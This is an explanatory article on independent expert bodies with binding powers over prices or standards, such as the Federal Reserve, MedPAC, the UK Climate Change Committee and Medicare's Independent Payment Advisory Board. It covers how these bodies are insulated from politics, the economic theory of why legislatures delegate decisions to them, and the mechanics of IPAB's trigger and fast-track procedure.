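# Independent expert bodies with binding powers over prices or standards, and why politicians resist them

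## What is an insulated expert body, and how much power can it hold?

In 2010 the US Congress created the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB), a panel of 15 experts on the costs of Medicare, the federal health insurance program mainly for older Americans. If Medicare's spending per person grew too fast, the board was to draw up cuts to the program's payments, which would take effect on a set date unless Congress passed a law to stop or replace them. Congress abolished the board before it had any members.

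An insulated expert body is a group of appointed specialists whose decisions elected politicians cannot easily direct, reverse or punish. IPAB is one example. Central banks are the best known, and legislatures have created others to deal with medical prices, financial markets and greenhouse gas emissions. A legislature can nearly always amend or repeal the statute that created the body, but how hard this is varies a great deal. It depends partly on how much power the body has over the outcome and partly on how well its members are protected from people who dislike the outcome. A body can have plenty of protection and no power, or the reverse.

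### Four levels of power

The weakest kind of expert body can only give advice. The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC) has advised Congress on Medicare since 1997. According to MedPAC's *What We Do*, its 17 commissioners meet in public, publish recommendations every March and June, and comment on the health department's proposed regulations. Congress has no obligation to act on any of this advice. *Five New MedPAC Members Appointed* (Betbeze, 2018), a trade-press report, described the commission as "regularly ignored by Congress", though this was a reporter's aside and not a count of recommendations adopted.

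A government can also bind itself to respond publicly to expert advice. The UK's Climate Change Committee (CCC) recommends "carbon budgets", which cap the country's total greenhouse gas emissions over five-year periods, and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Under the *Climate Change Act 2008*, ministers must lay a response to each progress report before Parliament by 15 October. If they set a carbon budget at a different level from the one the committee recommended, they must publish their reasons. The committee recommends the targets, but Parliament sets them, as LSE's *The role and influence of the UK's Committee on Climate Change* (2018) explains.

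This duty seems to work better at getting governments to accept emissions targets than at getting them to adopt the policies needed to meet them. The Institute for Government's *Committee on Climate Change* reports that, as of 2023, governments had accepted the CCC's advice on every carbon budget but resisted some of its ideas for meeting them, such as getting people to eat less meat. In June 2026 the government committed to an 87 percent cut in emissions by 2040, in line with the CCC's advice (Beament, *Government commits to 87% cut in UK's climate emissions by 2040*). That same month the CCC found that the government was not cutting emissions fast enough, and the Environmental Audit Committee took this up with CCC officials in September (*Progress on climate change mitigation*, 2026). In November another group of MPs, the ESNZ Committee, criticized ministers for failing to act on the CCC's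 recommendations. It is hard to know how much credit the duty deserves even for the targets, since the governments that accepted them mostly supported the goal anyway. It would face a harder test under the Conservatives or Reform UK, who both promise to drop net zero policies.

IPAB's power was stronger: its proposals were to take effect automatically unless overridden. An override is a vote or order by elected politicians that cancels or replaces an expert body's decision. KFF, a health policy research organization, contrasts the board with MedPAC in its *FAQs* (2017). The health department had to carry out IPAB's proposals, or savings of equal size that Congress chose instead. If Congress ignores a MedPAC report, payment rates stay where they were, whereas if it had ignored an IPAB proposal, the rates would have fallen. Passing a law through two chambers and past a president is difficult,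 which normally protects the status quo but under IPAB would have protected the experts' plan.

The board could not use this power whenever it liked. It needed a trigger, meaning a measured condition that must be met before a body's powers come into play. For IPAB the condition was a forecast that Medicare spending per person would grow faster than a target rate. The forecasts stayed under the target every year from 2013 to 2017, and that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB)* (2017), is why no president had nominated anyone to the board. (The Congressional Research Service is Congress's own research staff.)

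Other bodies make decisions that are final. In June 2026 the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee voted unanimously to hold its benchmark interest rate at between 3.5 and 3.75 percent for the fourth meeting in a row, as Coen (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Rules Trump Cannot Remove Lisa Cook From Fed*. President Trump had been pushing for lower rates, but nobody outside the committee had to approve the decision, and Congress had no waiting period in which to vote it down. Congress could still rewrite the law that governs the Fed, but that is much harder than rejecting one decision. The Fed must also pursue the goals that Congress has written into law, full employment and stable prices, though it decides which policies will best achieve them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Independence of Federal Financial Regulators* (2023).

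### How to insulate a body

Legislatures have several separate ways to protect a body from political pressure, and they rarely use all of them at once.

Whoever appoints an expert body's members can shape it without giving it orders. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, appoints MedPAC's commissioners. Ministers in London and in the devolved governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland appoint the CCC's members. The president was to nominate IPAB's members, after consulting each of the four party leaders in Congress about three seats, and the Senate was to confirm them. If the board failed to produce a proposal on time, for instance because it had no members, the job passed to the Secretary of Health and Human Services, a member of the president's cabinet. A president could therefore have moved the board's power into the administration by leaving its seats empty.

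Long terms of office outlast the politicians who made the appointments, and staggered terms, which expire in different years, stop any one government from replacing everybody at once. Fed governors serve 14 years, IPAB members would have served six, and MedPAC commissioners serve three. If terms are renewable, a member who hopes for another has a reason to please whoever grants it. Fed governors' terms are not renewable, but MedPAC commissioners' are, and IPAB members could have served two in a row.

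A long term gives an official little protection if a president can end it at will. For-cause removal protection means that an official can be dismissed only for stated reasons, such as neglect of duty. The Congressional Research Service's *The Independent Payment Advisory Board* notes that a president could have removed an IPAB member only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. Fed governors have similar protection, and in June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that Governor Lisa Cook could stay in office while she fights Trump's attempt to fire her. On the same day it upheld his firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission, as Khaleej Times' *US Supreme Court rejects Trump's unprecedented bid to fire Fed's Cook* (2026) reported, so this protection now depends heavily on the body. The British committee has a much weaker version. The *Climate Change Act 2008* lets ministers remove a member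 who, in their own opinion, is "unable or unfit" to do the job.

A legislature that votes on a body's budget every year can punish it without changing its legal powers. The Fed sets its own budget and pays for it from its own revenue. IPAB was to draw $15 million a year, rising with inflation, from Medicare's trust funds. MedPAC has to ask Congress for its funding, and the CCC is funded by grants, to which ministers may attach any conditions they think fit.

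Control of staff matters because a body without its own analysts has to get its numbers from the officials it is supposed to be independent of. IPAB could hire its own staff, but the forecast that triggered its powers would have come from the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare. The Congressional Research Service also doubted whether IPAB's budget would be enough, because it was only slightly bigger than MedPAC's and IPAB's job was much broader. The CCC also hires its own staff, but ministers must approve its choice of chief executive.

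Giving the body a narrow mandate in statute can also protect it, but this reduces its power. Politicians have fewer decisions to be angry about, and when they are angry, the body can say it did what the law required. Congress barred IPAB from rationing care, raising premiums, restricting benefits or changing who qualifies for Medicare. Until the end of the decade, the board also could not cut payments to certain providers, including hospitals, that together received about 37 percent of Medicare's benefit payments.

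Finally, limits on who can sue, when, and on what grounds add to an expert body's insulation, because a company that loses before the body may be able to get a judge to delay or undo the decision. The financial regulators have no general exemption from court review. IPAB got some protection from the ordinary rules on the timing of lawsuits. A federal appeals court dismissed a doctor's challenge to the board because the payment cuts he feared might never happen.

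All of these protections limit politicians' influence over a regulator, but the firms it regulates want influence too. Capture is when a regulator serves those firms instead of the public. The Congressional Research Service warned in a 2023 study that when elected officials lose influence over an agency, the regulated firms may gain it. Congress tried to guard against this with IPAB. Members could hold no other job, people who provide or manage Medicare services could not form a majority, and former members could not lobby on these matters for a year. But the same law called for employers and insurers to have places on the board, which the Congressional Research Service read as inviting influence from some interests.

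Real bodies are insulated in some ways and exposed in others. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, has several commissioners with fixed terms and a required balance between the parties, but Congress controls its budget. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer lending, gets its money from the Federal Reserve without a vote in Congress, but it has a single director, and the Supreme Court has struck down the rule that protected that director from being fired. The CCC may be the most unevenly insulated. Ministers choose its members, fund it, and can give it binding directions on how to go about its work. Much of its independence depends on a single clause that bars them from directing the content of its advice.

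| Body | Power | Who appoints | Terms and removal | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | Advice only | Comptroller General | Three years, staggered, renewable | Asks Congress for its budget |
| Climate Change Committee | Advice the government must answer | UK and devolved ministers | Vary by appointment; ministers can remove a member they consider unfit | Grants, on ministers' conditions |
| IPAB (repealed) | Automatic unless overridden | President, with Senate consent | Six years, staggered; removal only for neglect or malfeasance | Medicare trust funds, rising with inflation |
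| Federal Reserve governors | Final decisions | President, with Senate consent | 14 years, staggered; removal only for cause | Own revenue, own budget |

### Setting a price and setting a standard

Some of these bodies set prices, such as an interest rate or a fee for a medical service. Others set standards, which are rules about how people must make or do something, or how much harm they may cause. A carbon budget is closer to a standard than to a price. The politics of setting prices and setting standards can be quite different.

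A price cut takes a known sum from a known group on a known date. Before IPAB became law, Congress's budget office expected it to save $15.5 billion between 2015 and 2019, a period in which Medicare would spend $3.9 trillion. That is about 0.4 percent, or $60 a year for each person on Medicare. Hardly anyone would notice a cut that size if it were spread evenly, but the board would not have spread it evenly. Suppose it had taken the whole amount from one service that makes up 4 percent of Medicare's spending. The providers of that service would have lost a tenth of their Medicare income, and they would have known exactly how much they had lost and whom to blame. They might have lost income from private insurers too, because many of those insurers set their rates as a markup on Medicare's.

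The cost of a standard is usually harder to see. It goes into testing, redesign and delay, and customers pay some of it through prices that do not list it separately. Companies notice the cost and lobby, but most voters do not notice it. A standard can become as politically exposed as any price, though, once it reaches into people's homes. According to the CCC, meeting Britain's latest carbon budget will require households to replace boilers with heat pumps and switch to electric cars. Business News Wales' *Fairness Must Drive Seventh Carbon Budget Plans, MPs Tell Government* reports that MPs warned the public may not consent to costs that arrive early and unevenly when the benefits come later or are harder to see.

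Prices also make it easier to tell whether the body is doing its job. IPAB would have had a savings target in dollars, and anyone can compare the Fed's record with the inflation figures. Carbon budgets can be checked in a similar way, since governments can estimate tons of emissions. But a body with a clear target may pursue it at the expense of everything else. Some of IPAB's critics feared that a board ordered to cut spending would neglect the quality of care, and they wanted elected officials to make that tradeoff.

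A safety standard succeeds by preventing accidents, but nobody can directly count the accidents it prevented. A long period without accidents could mean that the standard works or that it was never needed. This weakens the body when companies complain about the expense, because they can document what they spent, while the benefit has to be estimated. It also makes it hard to specify in law what should trigger action. For Medicare, Congress could tell an actuary to compare two growth rates once a year. It is much less obvious what an official should measure to tell when a new technology has become too dangerous, at least before somebody gets hurt.

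## Why would a legislature give up a decision it could make itself?

Legislators usually want something in return for handing over power. Researchers have suggested that this might be a promise that other people believe, somebody else to take the blame for an unpopular decision, or expertise that they lack. Their reason affects how long the arrangement is likely to last. Legislators who wanted to make a promise believable will be tempted to break it as soon as keeping it hurts them. Those who wanted to avoid blame may be happy to leave the experts alone, as long as voters do blame the experts.

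### Credible commitment

A credible commitment is a promise others believe because the person who made it would find it hard to break. Governments need one when the best policy to announce today differs from the best policy to carry out later. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a flood plain where the government does not want anyone to build houses. It can announce that it will never pay for levees there. But if people build anyway, it becomes sensible to protect them, and because people know this, they build. Patents raise the same problem. Once somebody has invented a product, society would do best to let everyone copy it, but inventors who expected that would invent less.

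Economists call this problem time inconsistency. It arises even when everybody agrees on the goal and the government understands exactly what its policies do, so wiser or better-informed politicians would not solve it. Medicare may have a version of it. If hospitals expect Congress to cancel any payment cut that would hurt them, they have less reason to control their costs, and the cut then hurts them more.

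The best-known application is to inflation. Workers and employers agree on wages partly on the basis of how fast they expect prices to rise. If prices then rise faster than that, labor becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more people. A government that wants lower unemployment therefore has a reason to surprise people with inflation. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put this into a formula. In a simple version of it, society's loss in a given year is

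π²/2 − b(π − πᵉ)

where π is inflation in percent, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and b is the benefit of each percentage point of surprise inflation. The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises.

Suppose b is 4. If people expect stable prices and the government creates 4 percent inflation, the harm is 8 and the benefit of the surprise is 16, so society comes out 8 ahead. Above 4 percent, each extra bit of inflation does more harm than the surprise is worth. But 4 percent is the government's best choice whatever people expect, and people can work this out, so they come to expect it. The inflation then surprises nobody, unemployment is no lower than before, and the loss is 8. Keeping prices flat when people expect 4 percent would be worse, because inflation would be lower than expected and the loss would be 16.

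A government that could bind itself to zero inflation would have a loss of 0. Barro and Gordon asked whether a government's concern for its reputation could replace a binding rule. In their model, a government that breaks its promise loses the public's trust for one period, during which people expect 4 percent again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation therefore lowers the government's loss by 8 now and raises it by 8 in the next period, so any government that cares even slightly more about the present than the future will do it. Such a government can still keep a less ambitious promise. If it values the next period half as much as this one, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is about 1.3 percent. The less it cares about the future, as may happen before an election, the closer that figure gets to 4 percent.

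In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) proposed handing the decision to a central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does. In the example, a banker who weighs inflation twice as heavily as everybody else will choose 2 percent inflation, and society's loss falls from 8 to 2. A stricter banker would bring inflation closer to zero. But economies also suffer shocks, such as a jump in the price of oil, and a very strict banker would let unemployment rise too far to keep prices steady. Rogoff concluded that the ideal banker puts a large but finite extra weight on inflation.

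### The cost of an override

The weakness of this solution is that a government that appoints a strict banker can also overrule one. In *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (2021), Rogoff recalled that when he tried to publish the idea in the 1980s, referees objected that an independent central bank was just a veil the government could strip away whenever it liked. He answered that some friction in overruling the bank might be enough.

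In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann worked out how hard it should be for a government to override its central bank. In her model, a government that does so loses something, such as votes or reputation. Lossani, Natale and Tirelli (1996), in *Macroeconomics and Politics Revisited*, explain that the bank then does as it pleases in some circumstances and gives the government part of what it wants in others. Geraats (2007), in *Political Pressures and Monetary Mystique*, restates the model in a form that fits the example above. A banker who cares only about stable prices would choose zero inflation, but the government would gain 8 by overriding the banker and moving to 4 percent. If the government would lose 8 or more from an override, the banker can keep inflation at zero. If it would lose only 2, the banker will allow 2 percent inflation, because the government would then gain exactly 2 from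 an override and have no reason to attempt one.

In this model, the government never overrides the bank, but the threat of an override still influences the bank's decisions. A long record without overrides could therefore mean either that a body is independent or that its members have learned which decisions the government will tolerate.

A higher override cost is no longer always better once there are emergencies. Suppose that in one year out of ten a slump makes each point of surprise inflation worth 10 instead of 4, and nobody can predict which year. The table gives the results for different override costs. A negative loss means society does better than it would with permanently stable prices.

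| Cost of an override | Inflation in a normal year | Inflation in a crisis year | Society's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 10% | 9.0 |
| 2 | 2% | 8% | 1.8 |
| 8 | 0% | 6% | −1.4 |
| 50 or more | 0% | 0% | 0 |

When the penalty for an override is 8, the bank acts freely in normal years and yields in a crisis, which is better than even a perfectly kept promise of zero inflation. The crisis numbers are made up, so the 8 has no significance, but they illustrate Lohmann's result that the best arrangement can allow an override while penalizing it. Rogoff gives a real example of the danger of an unbreakable promise. Milton Friedman wanted the US Constitution to fix the growth rate of the money supply, which would have been a mistake because the way people make payments changed in ways he did not foresee.

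When an expert body's decisions take effect automatically unless overridden, the main design choice is how hard they are to override, and the legislature sets much of that difficulty by statute. It can let one chamber reject a proposal by simple majority, or it can require a new law that passes both chambers, survives a possible veto and makes the same savings elsewhere. If overriding is too easy, the experts will propose only what legislators would have accepted anyway, and the body is little more than an adviser. But if it is too hard, nobody can correct a bad decision, and legislators who cannot stop one proposal may attack the body itself.

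How well an independent body is protected depends on the easiest way politicians can get around it. Besides overriding a decision, they can leave seats empty, cut the budget or repeal the statute. Once overriding a single decision is as hard as abolishing the whole body, making overrides even harder gives the body very little extra protection.

How much a legislature loses by delegating also depends partly on who holds power. Lohmann (1998), in *Federalism and Central Bank Independence*, found that the independence of Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, rose and fell with party control of the points in the federal system where opponents could block a change. Vaubel disagreed in *Comment on Susanne Lohmann*, arguing that the composition of the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the German states, made no difference to the bank's autonomy.

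An expert body can also discourage intervention by being hard to understand. Geraats shows that a government will hesitate to intervene if it cannot tell whether a central bank is pursuing its own goals or reacting to economic data that only the bank has seen. She suggests that this helped the Federal Reserve keep Congress from intervening during its painful fight against inflation in the early 1980s. The finding is awkward for anyone who wants experts to be open about their reasoning. She recommends granting independence first and demanding transparency afterward.

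### Do independent central banks have lower inflation?

Central banks are the best place to test this, because there are many of them and inflation is easy to measure. Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers published the best-known comparison in 1993, covering 16 rich countries from 1955 to 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 percent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 percent in New Zealand and Spain, which had the least independent ones. Independence had no clear relationship with how much output fluctuated, so the lower inflation seemed to have no downside, a better result than Rogoff's theory predicted. Lossani and colleagues suggest this is because a strict central bank, though it may respond badly to shocks, also prevents the swings that politicians cause when a new party takes office.

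Later experience also suggests that central bank independence lowers inflation. Rogoff notes that 45 countries had inflation above 40 percent as recently as 1992, while in 2019 the International Monetary Fund was forecasting 1.6 percent for advanced economies. He gives some credit to cheap Chinese imports and computers, but he thinks independence contributed most, because inflation fell in different countries at about the time each made its central bank independent.

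The main objection is that countries that hate inflation may be the ones that create independent central banks. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923 and might have insisted on low inflation whatever the Bundesbank's legal status. The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that low inflation depends on powerful groups that oppose it, especially in the financial sector, and that these groups also support independent central banks. Rogoff's point about timing does not fully resolve this objection. A public fed up with inflation by the 1980s would have wanted both lower inflation and a tougher central bank, and could have got them at the same time.

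More recent studies measure political pressure directly instead of relying on central banks' legal independence. Carola Binder used country reports to track 118 central banks from 2010 onward. On average, about a tenth of them were under political pressure, and pressure was associated with higher and more persistent inflation. Some of the causation may run the other way, since high inflation leads to high interest rates, which politicians complain about.

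Thomas Drechsel tried to get around this problem for the United States. He collected records of presidents' personal contacts with Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016, and used Richard Nixon's well-documented campaign for lower rates to separate pressure from ordinary meetings. He estimated that pressure raised prices for years but did not raise output, as the simple model predicts. His method relies heavily on one president, but together with the cross-country pattern, his results are decent evidence that independence itself helps keep inflation low. They don't show how much it helps.

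### Blame avoidance

Legislators may give up a decision to avoid blame for unpopular results, rather than to bind themselves for the public good. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in 1986 that voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, so politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about claiming credit.

The closure of American military bases is a good example, which *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran, 1999) describes from the legislators' point of view. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental study before any closure, and closures stopped for twelve years. When the Defense Department planned to shrink Loring Air Force Base in Maine, opponents formed a "Save Loring Committee", the Senate passed a bill to protect the base, and the department gave up. By the late 1980s many members wanted the savings, but writing the list of bases to close themselves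 meant singling out colleagues' districts.

In 1988 Congress gave an independent commission the job of choosing which military bases to close. The commission's whole list would take effect unless Congress voted to reject it, so a member could support closures in general while protesting loudly about the one back home. Congress could have left the choice to the Defense Department, but its Democratic majority feared that a Republican administration would target Democratic districts. Their fear was reasonable, since two years later the defense secretary, Dick Cheney, proposed his own list, in which Democratic districts would have suffered over 99 percent of the job losses.

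Alesina and Tabellini argue in *Why Do Politicians Delegate?* (2005) that politicians who want reelection will hand over risky policies so that unelected officials take the blame if things go wrong, but will keep policies that let them reward groups of supporters or attract campaign contributions. This suggests that they would be reluctant to let a board set medical prices. Medicare's payment rates move billions of dollars between hospitals, doctors, drug companies and insurers, all of whom can lobby and donate.

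Delegating to avoid blame also works less well when decisions take effect automatically unless the legislature overrides them. Legislators who could have voted to stop a decision have to explain why the vote failed or never took place. The override makes the arrangement more democratic, but it also brings back some of the blame that legislators could avoid if they had no say.

### Expertise

Legislatures also delegate because they lack the knowledge or time to decide everything themselves. Epstein and O'Halloran compare Congress to a company that must choose between making a part and buying it. Congress can write detailed rules through its committees, which takes work and invites deals between members, or let an agency decide and accept that the agency may have its own aims.

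Legislators readily give up decisions about airline safety because the subject is technical and they get no credit for preventing crashes, which make front-page news when they happen. Taxes are technical too, but members of Congress can use them to favor particular industries, so they write the details themselves. The Tax Reform Act of 1969 had 136 major provisions, and only 3 of them gave the executive branch any real authority. Across 257 important laws passed after the Second World War, Epstein and O'Halloran found that bills from the Armed Services Committee delegated the most. Bills from Ways and Means, the House committee that writes tax law and also handles much of Medicare, were among those that delegated the least. Congress also gave agencies less power, and put more restrictions on them, when the president came from the other party.

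The need for expertise cannot fully explain why a legislature would give experts binding power, though. Congress already had MedPAC to advise it on what Medicare should pay, and could have voted to follow that advice. Legislators who lack knowledge have a reason to consult experts, but letting the experts' answer take effect without a vote requires a further explanation, such as a lack of time, a fear of blame or doubts about their own willpower.

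Alesina and Tabellini's *Bureaucrats or Politicians?* (2007) compares how well politicians and senior officials would do different tasks. It assumes that politicians want to do just well enough to win the next election, while senior officials want to look as talented as possible to their peers and future employers. Officials therefore have more incentive to work hard at difficult tasks, where talent varies a lot and good results are a sign of ability. They are also the better choice when politicians have trouble keeping promises or when interest groups have a lot at stake. Politicians do better when a policy needs flexibility, affects many other policies, or requires compensating the people who lose from it.

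Dividing up money is the hardest case. In the model, three voters share a cake. A politician needs only two of their votes, so he gives those two voters half each and the third nothing. An official with orders to be fair would give everyone a third, and voters who did not know which group they would end up in would prefer the official. Some evidence comes from India, which has had two bodies that distribute money to the states. A study by Stuti Khemani found that the independent one followed the official fairness criteria more closely than the one made up of politicians. But politicians have a strong reason not to delegate this task, because choosing who gets the money helps them stay in office.

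By these criteria, both officials and politicians should have a role in setting Medicare's payments. Delegating to officials makes sense because providers have a huge amount at stake and Congress has trouble saying no to them. But cuts leave some people worse off and affect the rest of the health system, so politicians should be involved too.

### When is it legitimate?

Even if experts would make better decisions, voters cannot remove them when they make bad ones. Experts also have their own interests, and Vaubel quotes Milton Friedman's suspicion that central bankers care most about avoiding accountability and gaining prestige. The financial crisis of 2008 made such complaints harder to dismiss because, as an article from the Cato Institute points out, governments had by then given central bankers most of the tools of economic management. Rogoff defends independent control of interest rates,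 but he accepts that some of what central banks did after the crisis, such as buying government bonds on a huge scale, extended into decisions about public finance that normally belong to elected governments.

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, argues in *Unelected Power* (2018) that a legislature should give a policy to an independent agency only if it can state the goal clearly and society's preferences about that goal are fairly stable. Politicians must also have trouble keeping their promises on the policy, and there must be good reason to expect the agency's tools to work. The agency must not have to make big choices about society's values or about who gains and who loses. Tucker also wants the legislature to be able to oversee the agency, and the agency to publish the principles that guide its decisions. Under his tests, a need for expertise does not justify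 delegation by itself, because experts can advise a minister who then decides, and a wish to avoid blame does not justify it at all.

A central bank that sets interest rates to meet an inflation target does fairly well on these tests, though higher rates still help savers and hurt borrowers. IPAB is a harder case. Its savings target was clear, and Congress had trouble sticking to its own spending limits. But Democrats and Republicans disagreed about how to restrain Medicare, and every payment cut would have hurt somebody in particular. The board could not ration care or reduce benefits, so it did not have to make the biggest value judgments. That left it with the prices paid to providers, but people who thought low prices would drive doctors out of Medicare did not see those as purely technical.

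## How was Medicare's payment board meant to work?

The Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB) was a much narrower version of an earlier idea. Around the end of 2006 Tom Daschle, a former leader of the Senate's Democrats, proposed a "Federal Health Reserve" in an essay for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. Its members would be independent experts confirmed by the Senate, like the governors of the Federal Reserve. They would rank medical services by health benefits and cost-effectiveness, and every federal health program would have to use the ranking to decide what to cover for the close to 100 million people those programs insured. Daschle called this "an extraordinary delegation of power", but he thought elected officials could not make such decisions well.

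In his 2008 book *Critical*, Daschle renamed it the Federal Health Board and added duties such as defining a minimum package of benefits and approving or setting prices for new procedures. He blamed the failure of earlier health reforms on voters' distrust of politicians, which an expert board might avoid. In a review of the book, the political scientist White (2008) liked the proposed institutions but thought Daschle was far too optimistic about the country's political divisions.

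In June 2009 Senator Jay Rockefeller introduced a bill to turn MedPAC, Congress's advisory commission on Medicare, into an agency that could decide what Medicare covered and what it paid. The agency would have had to cut spending by at least 1.5 percent a year. In July the Obama administration sent Congress a milder plan for a five-member Independent Medicare Advisory Council. The president could have put the council's recommendations into effect unless Congress disapproved, much like the process for closing military bases.

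The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of bills for Congress, warned that such plans would shift some power from Congress to the president. It also expected the council to save only $2 billion over ten years. California Healthline's *CBO Report Says Plan for Medicare Panel Won't Have Big Effect* reported that this was partly because the bill neither told the council to reduce spending nor set a target. CBO thought a council with broad authority, savings targets and a fallback of across-the-board cuts would save considerably more, and the *Economists letter to President re IMAC* endorsed this. The 2010 law included targets, but it gave the board much less authority than Daschle had wanted, and its fallback relied on a cabinet member instead of an automatic cut.

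### Fifteen full-time members

The U.S. Code's *Independent Payment Advisory Board* (2011) provided for a board of 15 voting members, joined by the Health Secretary and the heads of two of the department's agencies, who would not vote. The president had to consult party leaders in Congress about 12 of the seats, but he did not have to take their advice or keep a balance between the parties, so Senate confirmation was the only real check on his choices.

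The law set six-year terms but gave five of the first members one year and another five three years, so that the terms would be staggered. The president could remove members only for neglect of duty or malfeasance, and so could not fire them over a payment cut.

The law called for experts in fields such as health finance, actuarial science and hospital management, along with doctors and representatives of consumers and the elderly. Medicare providers could not form a majority, but it was unclear how to apply this rule because members could not hold any other job. The Congressional Research Service asked whether a retired executive of a Medicare insurance plan would count as a provider. It also doubted that leading doctors would give up their work for a full-time post that paid $165,300 in 2011.

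If every seat had been filled, eight members would have made a quorum. A majority of those present could approve a proposal, so as few as five members could have changed what Medicare paid.

### The trigger

By April 30 each year, the chief actuary of the agency that runs Medicare had to compare the growth in Medicare spending per person with a target rate. The actuary left out spending covered by premiums and averaged the growth over the current year, the two before it and the two after it. Until 2017, the target was the midpoint between general inflation and medical inflation over the same five years. From 2018, it would be the growth in the country's economic output per person plus one percentage point.

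The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (2017) published these figures for that year's decision:

| Growth in | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 | Five-year average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare spending per person | 2.03% | 1.11% | 0.44% | 1.51% | 5.72% | 2.14% |
| Consumer prices | 0.12% | 1.24% | 2.20% | 3.01% | 2.65% | 1.84% |
| Medical prices | 2.63% | 3.94% | 4.11% | 4.62% | 4.26% | 3.91% |

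The target was 2.87 percent, halfway between 1.84 and 3.91 percent. Medicare's 2.14 percent was below it, so the process ended for the year.

The actuary expected spending per person to rise by 5.72 percent in 2019, about twice the target, but four years of slow growth kept the average below the target. With the other figures unchanged, growth in 2019 would have had to reach about 9.5 percent to set off the trigger. The margin was much smaller a year earlier, when Medicare growth was put at about 2.2 percent and the target at about 2.3 percent, according to figures from the 2016 decision reproduced by the Congressional Research Service.

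The law also told the actuary to assume that doctors' fees would stay flat when forecasting Medicare's growth. An older formula kept scheduling cuts to those fees, but Congress kept canceling them, so a forecast that included the cuts would probably have understated growth.

When the law passed, the trigger seemed likely to go off often. The actuary tested the formula on past data and found that Medicare's spending growth had been below the target in only 4 of the previous 25 years. But growth then slowed sharply. By 2017 Medicare's trustees expected the first trigger in 2021, and the Congressional Research Service attributed much of that delay to the change in the target formula.

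### A year over the target

If growth did exceed the target, the law fixed the minimum that the board had to save:

required savings = Medicare's projected spending × the smaller of the excess and the cap

The excess is the gap between the two growth rates. The cap was 0.5 percent for cuts taking effect in 2015, 1 percent for 2016, 1.25 percent for 2017 and 1.5 percent from 2018 on.

In a hypothetical example from the Congressional Research Service, Medicare spends $600 billion and growth averages 4.99 percent, which is 1.67 percentage points above the target of 3.32 percent. Under the 2015 cap, the board would have to save 0.5 percent of the $600 billion, or $3 billion. The table also shows the results for a smaller excess or a later year's cap.

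| Excess over target | Cap | Required savings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 points | 0.5% | $2.1 billion |
| 1.67 points | 0.5% | $3 billion |
| 1.67 points | 1.5% | $9 billion |
| 1.67 points | none | $10 billion |

Medicare spending could therefore still exceed the target. If spending per person grew by 4.99 percent a year for five years instead of 3.32 percent, it would end up about 8 percent higher, but the law could require the board to cut at most 1.5 percent in one year. Small cuts could still add up, because a lower payment rate normally stays lower in later years.

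### From proposal to payment cut

It would have taken almost two years to get from the actuary's decision to a full year of lower payments.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Year 1, April 30 | The actuary compares growth with the target |
| Year 1, September 1 | The board sends a draft to MedPAC and the Health Secretary for comment |
| Year 2, January 15 | The board sends its proposal to Congress and the president |
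| Year 2, January 25 | The Secretary submits a plan if the board has failed to |
| Year 2, April 1 | Deadline for committees in Congress to approve a bill |
| Year 2, August 15 | The Secretary starts carrying out the proposal, unless Congress has passed a law to stop it |
| Year 2, October 1 | New rates begin for services whose rates change with the government's fiscal year |
| Year 3, January 1 | New rates begin for private Medicare plans and services whose rates change with the calendar year |

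The board would have had only four months to write its draft, or less if the actuary's decision came late. The 2017 decision is dated July 13, ten weeks after the legal deadline. If it had required a draft, the board would have had seven weeks to write it.

Each proposal had to meet the savings requirement without raising Medicare's total spending over the following ten years, and the actuary had to certify that it did both. This stopped the board from pushing costs into the future. The board also had to explain every recommendation and attach a bill that would put the whole proposal into law.

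The law barred the board from recommending rationing, cuts to benefits or eligibility, or increases in taxes, premiums or charges to patients, such as deductibles and copayments, but did not define rationing. The House Committee on Ways and Means' *Protecting Seniors Access to Medicare Act* (2017) argued that the board could ration care indirectly, by lowering the payment for a treatment until nobody would provide it.

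The board could mostly change how much Medicare paid and how it paid. Hospitals and hospices were exempt until 2020 because the 2010 law already reduced their payment rates. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank that supported the board, hospitals had agreed to those reductions to help pay for health reform. The board's cuts would therefore fall on doctors, nursing homes, home health agencies, dialysis centers, drug plans and private Medicare plans.

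The board could also have tried subtler changes than cuts, such as paying more for treatments that work well and less for those that don't. But the savings had to appear in a single year, and such reforms often take several years to save any money. The Congressional Research Service therefore expected the board to lean toward plain cuts in payment rates.

From August 15, the Secretary had to carry out the recommendations. She could issue the necessary rules first and take public comments afterward, and the law barred courts from reviewing how she did it. With one more exception starting in 2019, she would skip a year's cuts if the board had also had to make a proposal the year before and Medicare was growing more slowly than the country's health spending as a whole. She could not skip two years in a row, so CBO expected cuts about every other year even if growth stayed above the target.

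### How Congress could respond

Congress gave the board's proposals a fast-track procedure that set deadlines and limited debate and amendment. The majority leaders had to introduce the board's bill on the day it arrived. If the committees did nothing by April 1, they lost control of it. In the Senate, where opponents can normally delay a bill by refusing to end debate, a simple majority could bring this one to the floor, and a final vote would follow within 30 hours.

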